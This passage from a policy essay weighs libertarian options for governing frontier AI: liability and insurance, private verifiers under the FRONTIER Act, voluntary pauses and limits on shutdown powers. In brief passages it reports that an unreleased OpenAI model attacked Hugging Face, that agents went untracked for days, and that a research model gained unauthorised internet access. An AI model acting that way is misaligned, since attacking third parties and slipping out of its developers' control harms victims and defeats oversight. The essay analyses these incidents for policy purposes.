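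Suppose that releasing a model carries a 10% chance of a $50 million accident and a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The $100 billion company could never pay the last $900 billion of the catastrophe, which has an expected cost of:

0.1% × $900 billion = $900 million

To make the company take that cost into account, a court would add it to the bill for the small accident. Since the small accident has only one chance in ten of happening, the punitive damages would be:

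$900 million ÷ 10% = $9 billion

The company would then have a reason to prevent the catastrophe while it can still pay. The July attack on Hugging Face is roughly the kind of case this rule is for, since it did little damage but showed that OpenAI could lose track of its agents for days.

American courts would probably object to the sum. It is 180 times the victim's loss, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards of ten or more times the loss will seldom satisfy the Constitution. The award also depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If the jury put it at 1% instead of 0.1%, the company would owe $90 billion and might not survive. Libertarians who distrust officials' guesses about AI risk have no obvious reason to trust a jury's. Still, a jury decides one case on evidence that both sides have tested, and the product stays on sale in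 the meantime.

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, so that money beyond their own assets would be available to pay for accidents. Insurers would inspect developers, much as a regulator might, and charge careless ones more, but developers could change insurers. In Shavell's analysis, such pricing makes a company more careful only if the insurer can observe its precautions. Insurers also have few past AI accidents on which to base prices. The American property and casualty insurance industry has roughly $1 trillion of capital in total, so it could not cover a $1 trillion accident and remain in business.

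Compulsory insurance can come with a cap on liability, as it does for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress first passed in 1957, makes reactor owners buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. It also limits what they owe, currently to about $16 billion, a small fraction of the highest estimate of Fukushima's cost. Libertarians have long attacked the cap as a subsidy. Without a cap, though, insurers might refuse to cover frontier AI, and requiring insurance would then effectively ban it even though legislators had never voted for a ban.

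Some libertarians want to keep ordinary liability but block new kinds. In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, Frazier (2025) drafted a federal law that would, for three years, stop states from licensing developers or writing special liability rules for model development. General product liability law would still apply. In *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, Ball (2025) likewise proposed to "clarify and reinforce the common law", the rules that judges develop case by case, during a three-year "learning period". Judges could still adopt parts of Weil's plan under either proposal, but state legislatures would have trouble helping them.

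### Private inspectors

Dean Ball, who wrote that draft, is the best-known advocate of private oversight. Fortune (2026) calls him a libertarian thinker, and he worked briefly on the Trump administration's AI policy in 2025. His essay *What Should Be Done* calls the June executive order an involuntary licensing regime and proposes that the government license private auditors to inspect the largest developers. He argues that private bodies can pay experts more than an agency can, buy computing power faster and win more trust abroad. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the essay, as he disclosed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favour some version of the idea.

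Ball wants auditors to examine the company instead of each model, because a developer produces many models, changes them often and may use its most dangerous one only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) made the same case a year earlier in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Under this approach no model has to wait for a certificate, which removes much of the delay that critics of FDA-style approval fear.

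Companies need a reason to volunteer for inspection. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes protecting certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, suggests a similar bargain in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026). CAISI, a federal office, would identify the industry's best safety practices, and a model that met them would be protected from state-law liability for the kind of risk they address. Developers would then compete on safety, but if the whole industry were careless, even its best practices might be poor.

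Both bargains reduce liability in exchange for inspection. The study of medical devices suggests this could be a bad trade, because makers seem to have become more careful after they lost a similar defence in court. A certificate that counted as evidence of care, but did not end the lawsuit, would preserve more of the incentive to be careful.

### Who would check the inspectors?

A bill in Congress would make private inspection compulsory for the largest developers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to hire an "independent verification organization" if over the past three years it took in more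 than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license these verifiers and could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the requirement to smaller firms.

The verifier must judge whether a developer's precautions are enough to make the benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to respond with its planned fixes, and the verifier then has seven days to assess them. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

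A verifier can't block a release. The bill sets no specific fine for rejecting a verifier's advice, though the Under Secretary's rules could sometimes require repairs. But the developer must publish the report, with secrets removed, and an unfavorable one would worry customers and insurers.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a member of Fathom, the organisation that developed the idea, compares this kind of verification to an "independent crash test". But a crash test has a measurable result, while weighing a model's benefits against possible deaths is partly a political judgment. Ball, quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, would let political institutions decide how safe is safe enough and leave only the measuring to technical bodies. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers much of the responsibility for both.

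The developer also chooses its own verifier. Suppose a verifier has three clients who each pay $40 million a year. A harsh report might cost it a third of its income, because the client could move to a more lenient competitor. This pressure would be strong because only a handful of developers are large enough to need a verifier. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but says it lacks "truly independent verification".

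The bill has some defences. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding sources and show that they are independent of the industry. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended a sufficient repair. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the market was working. Developers below the top tier would need only a simpler annual audit, and the bill forbids any payment for that audit that depends on the result. It leaves the equivalent rule for verifiers to the Under Secretary.

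Although the plan is presented as market-based, verifiers would face almost no liability. After a catastrophe, nobody could sue a licensed verifier for lost property. Injured people and the families of the dead would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Verifiers might refuse the work without some protection, but protection this broad removes the penalty that libertarians usually rely on to keep private inspectors honest.

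A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat points to a better safeguard. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI model, but Congress could copy the payment system. The arrangement would then no longer be a market, because developers could not choose their verifiers.

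Supporters of "regulatory markets", in which private companies compete to supply regulation, may object to that. Hadfield (2026) argues that such markets would encourage companies to invent better methods of oversight. But there are few examples to learn from, and *Liability for Misuse of Models* points out that Ball's own example, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, is close to a monopoly.

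Private verifiers would also be open to political influence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. Ball sees private bodies as a partial answer to this, but the FRONTIER Act lets a political appointee revoke a verifier's licence, so an administration that wanted to punish a developer could pressure its verifier.

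Inspection can also turn into licensing. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting of models and names private verifiers as one of the two best ways to do it. Ball himself says the government could require certificates from the largest developers "in order to participate in the AI field". A developer that failed a private company's inspection would then be out of business, much as if the government had refused it a license.

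### What companies do on their own

A company that fears lawsuits and lost customers may pause work on its models without being told to, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some training, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October, it halted training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

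These pauses are evidence for voluntary control. OpenAI lost time in a close race by pausing, and it could act on information that no official had. The halt system also weakens one complaint about kill-switch laws, since requiring a switch hardly burdens a company that has already built one. A libertarian can reply that this makes the law unnecessary, at least for OpenAI.

But both pauses came after OpenAI had lost control of something, and the September incident happened even though OpenAI had tightened its controls over the summer. A fast switch also helps little until somebody notices the problem, which took OpenAI eight days in July.

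Each week of a pause is also expensive because, as Ball notes, developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. A company might accept an 11-day pause but not a six-month one, even if the danger required it. Rivals could agree to hold back products together, but that might break antitrust law.

Outsiders also struggle to check a company's claims about its precautions. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed them. European law already requires developers to report serious incidents, yet OpenAI did not report one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests this may be partly because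 the scope of the duty is unclear. A precise duty to report would make voluntary restraint easier to trust, and the company would still decide whether to stop.

### A law that binds officials

The June shutdown persuaded several critics of regulation that a narrow statute was better than none. Londoño asks Congress for rules that cover only significant risks and include checks on the officials who apply them. Neil Chilson's newsletter, Out of Control, calls for clear standards and transparent procedures under civilian authorities, and warns against letting the military take over.

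The Center for Data Innovation goes further and describes how a shutdown should work. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado models the process on how security researchers report software flaws. Officials would tell the company about the weakness in confidence and set a deadline for fixing it. If the fix failed, they could restrict one function or one group of users before considering a full shutdown. They would also have to show that foreign and downloadable models could not already do the same thing. Maldonado points out that Mythos 5 first came back for about 100 approved institutions, so a narrower remedy had been available from the start.

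| Proposal | Who would judge the danger | Could officials shut down a model? | Main limit on officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Londoño | Officials acting under a statute | Not specified | Rules for significant risks only, with outside checks |
| Out of Control | Civilian officials | Not specified | Clear standards and open procedures |
| Ball | Licensed private auditors | Not proposed | Auditors, not officials, do the inspecting |
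| Maldonado | Officials using defined thresholds | Yes, if narrower remedies fail | Notice, time to repair and an appeal |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, sometimes after a verifier's warning | Yes | Written reasons, expiry dates and a hearing |

The FRONTIER Act also contains a shutdown power, which has attracted much less attention than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is broader in some ways, because it includes developers of any revenue and applies to training and internal use. It could therefore have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

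The limits are also much stronger. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the fault first. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. At a hearing, the company could see the information behind the order, and the government would have to prove its case. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders and notify Congress of any order within three days.

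If this bill had been law on 12 June, when Commerce acted against Anthropic, Lutnick could have skipped the notice only by explaining in writing why there was no time for it. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing at once, and Commerce would have had to decide within 30 days. But courts may review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. An order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, so all 18 days of the actual shutdown could have passed before a judge assessed the strength of the evidence. Allowing a court to hear the case within a week would remove the bill's worst defect.

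Unlike most shutdown proposals, the bill also directly addresses the fear that a new power would simply be added to the old ones. It would be the only legal means for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another export-control letter on that ground would be unenforceable. Officials might still avoid this limit by citing a lesser danger or a different reason, as the June letter did when it mentioned military-intelligence users.

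### Can a shutdown power ever be acceptable?

Critics of the June order agreed that it was arbitrary but disagreed about what should replace it. Maldonado would accept a power to switch off models if the law restrained it properly. The CyberScoop opinion article urges Congress to reject the AI Kill Switch Act, and the Washington Examiner article on the same bill argues that a kill switch would itself cause a disaster. Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have left the companies in control of the switch, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute wants Congress to prohibit most federal regulation of AI.

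Londoño and Chilson are somewhere between these positions, because neither says what officials could do about a model that failed to meet the clear standards both want. The law could require officials to ask a judge before they stop anything, as California's SB 1047 would have done, with a procedure fast enough for an emergency. A libertarian who accepts court orders against a polluting factory would struggle to object in principle.

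Libertarians who reject every shutdown power can cite Higgs and predict that Congress will widen any power it grants. Others who would accept a limited power can point out that officials shut down two models in June without such a law and could do so again. Congress has not yet chosen between these positions. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But two days later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.
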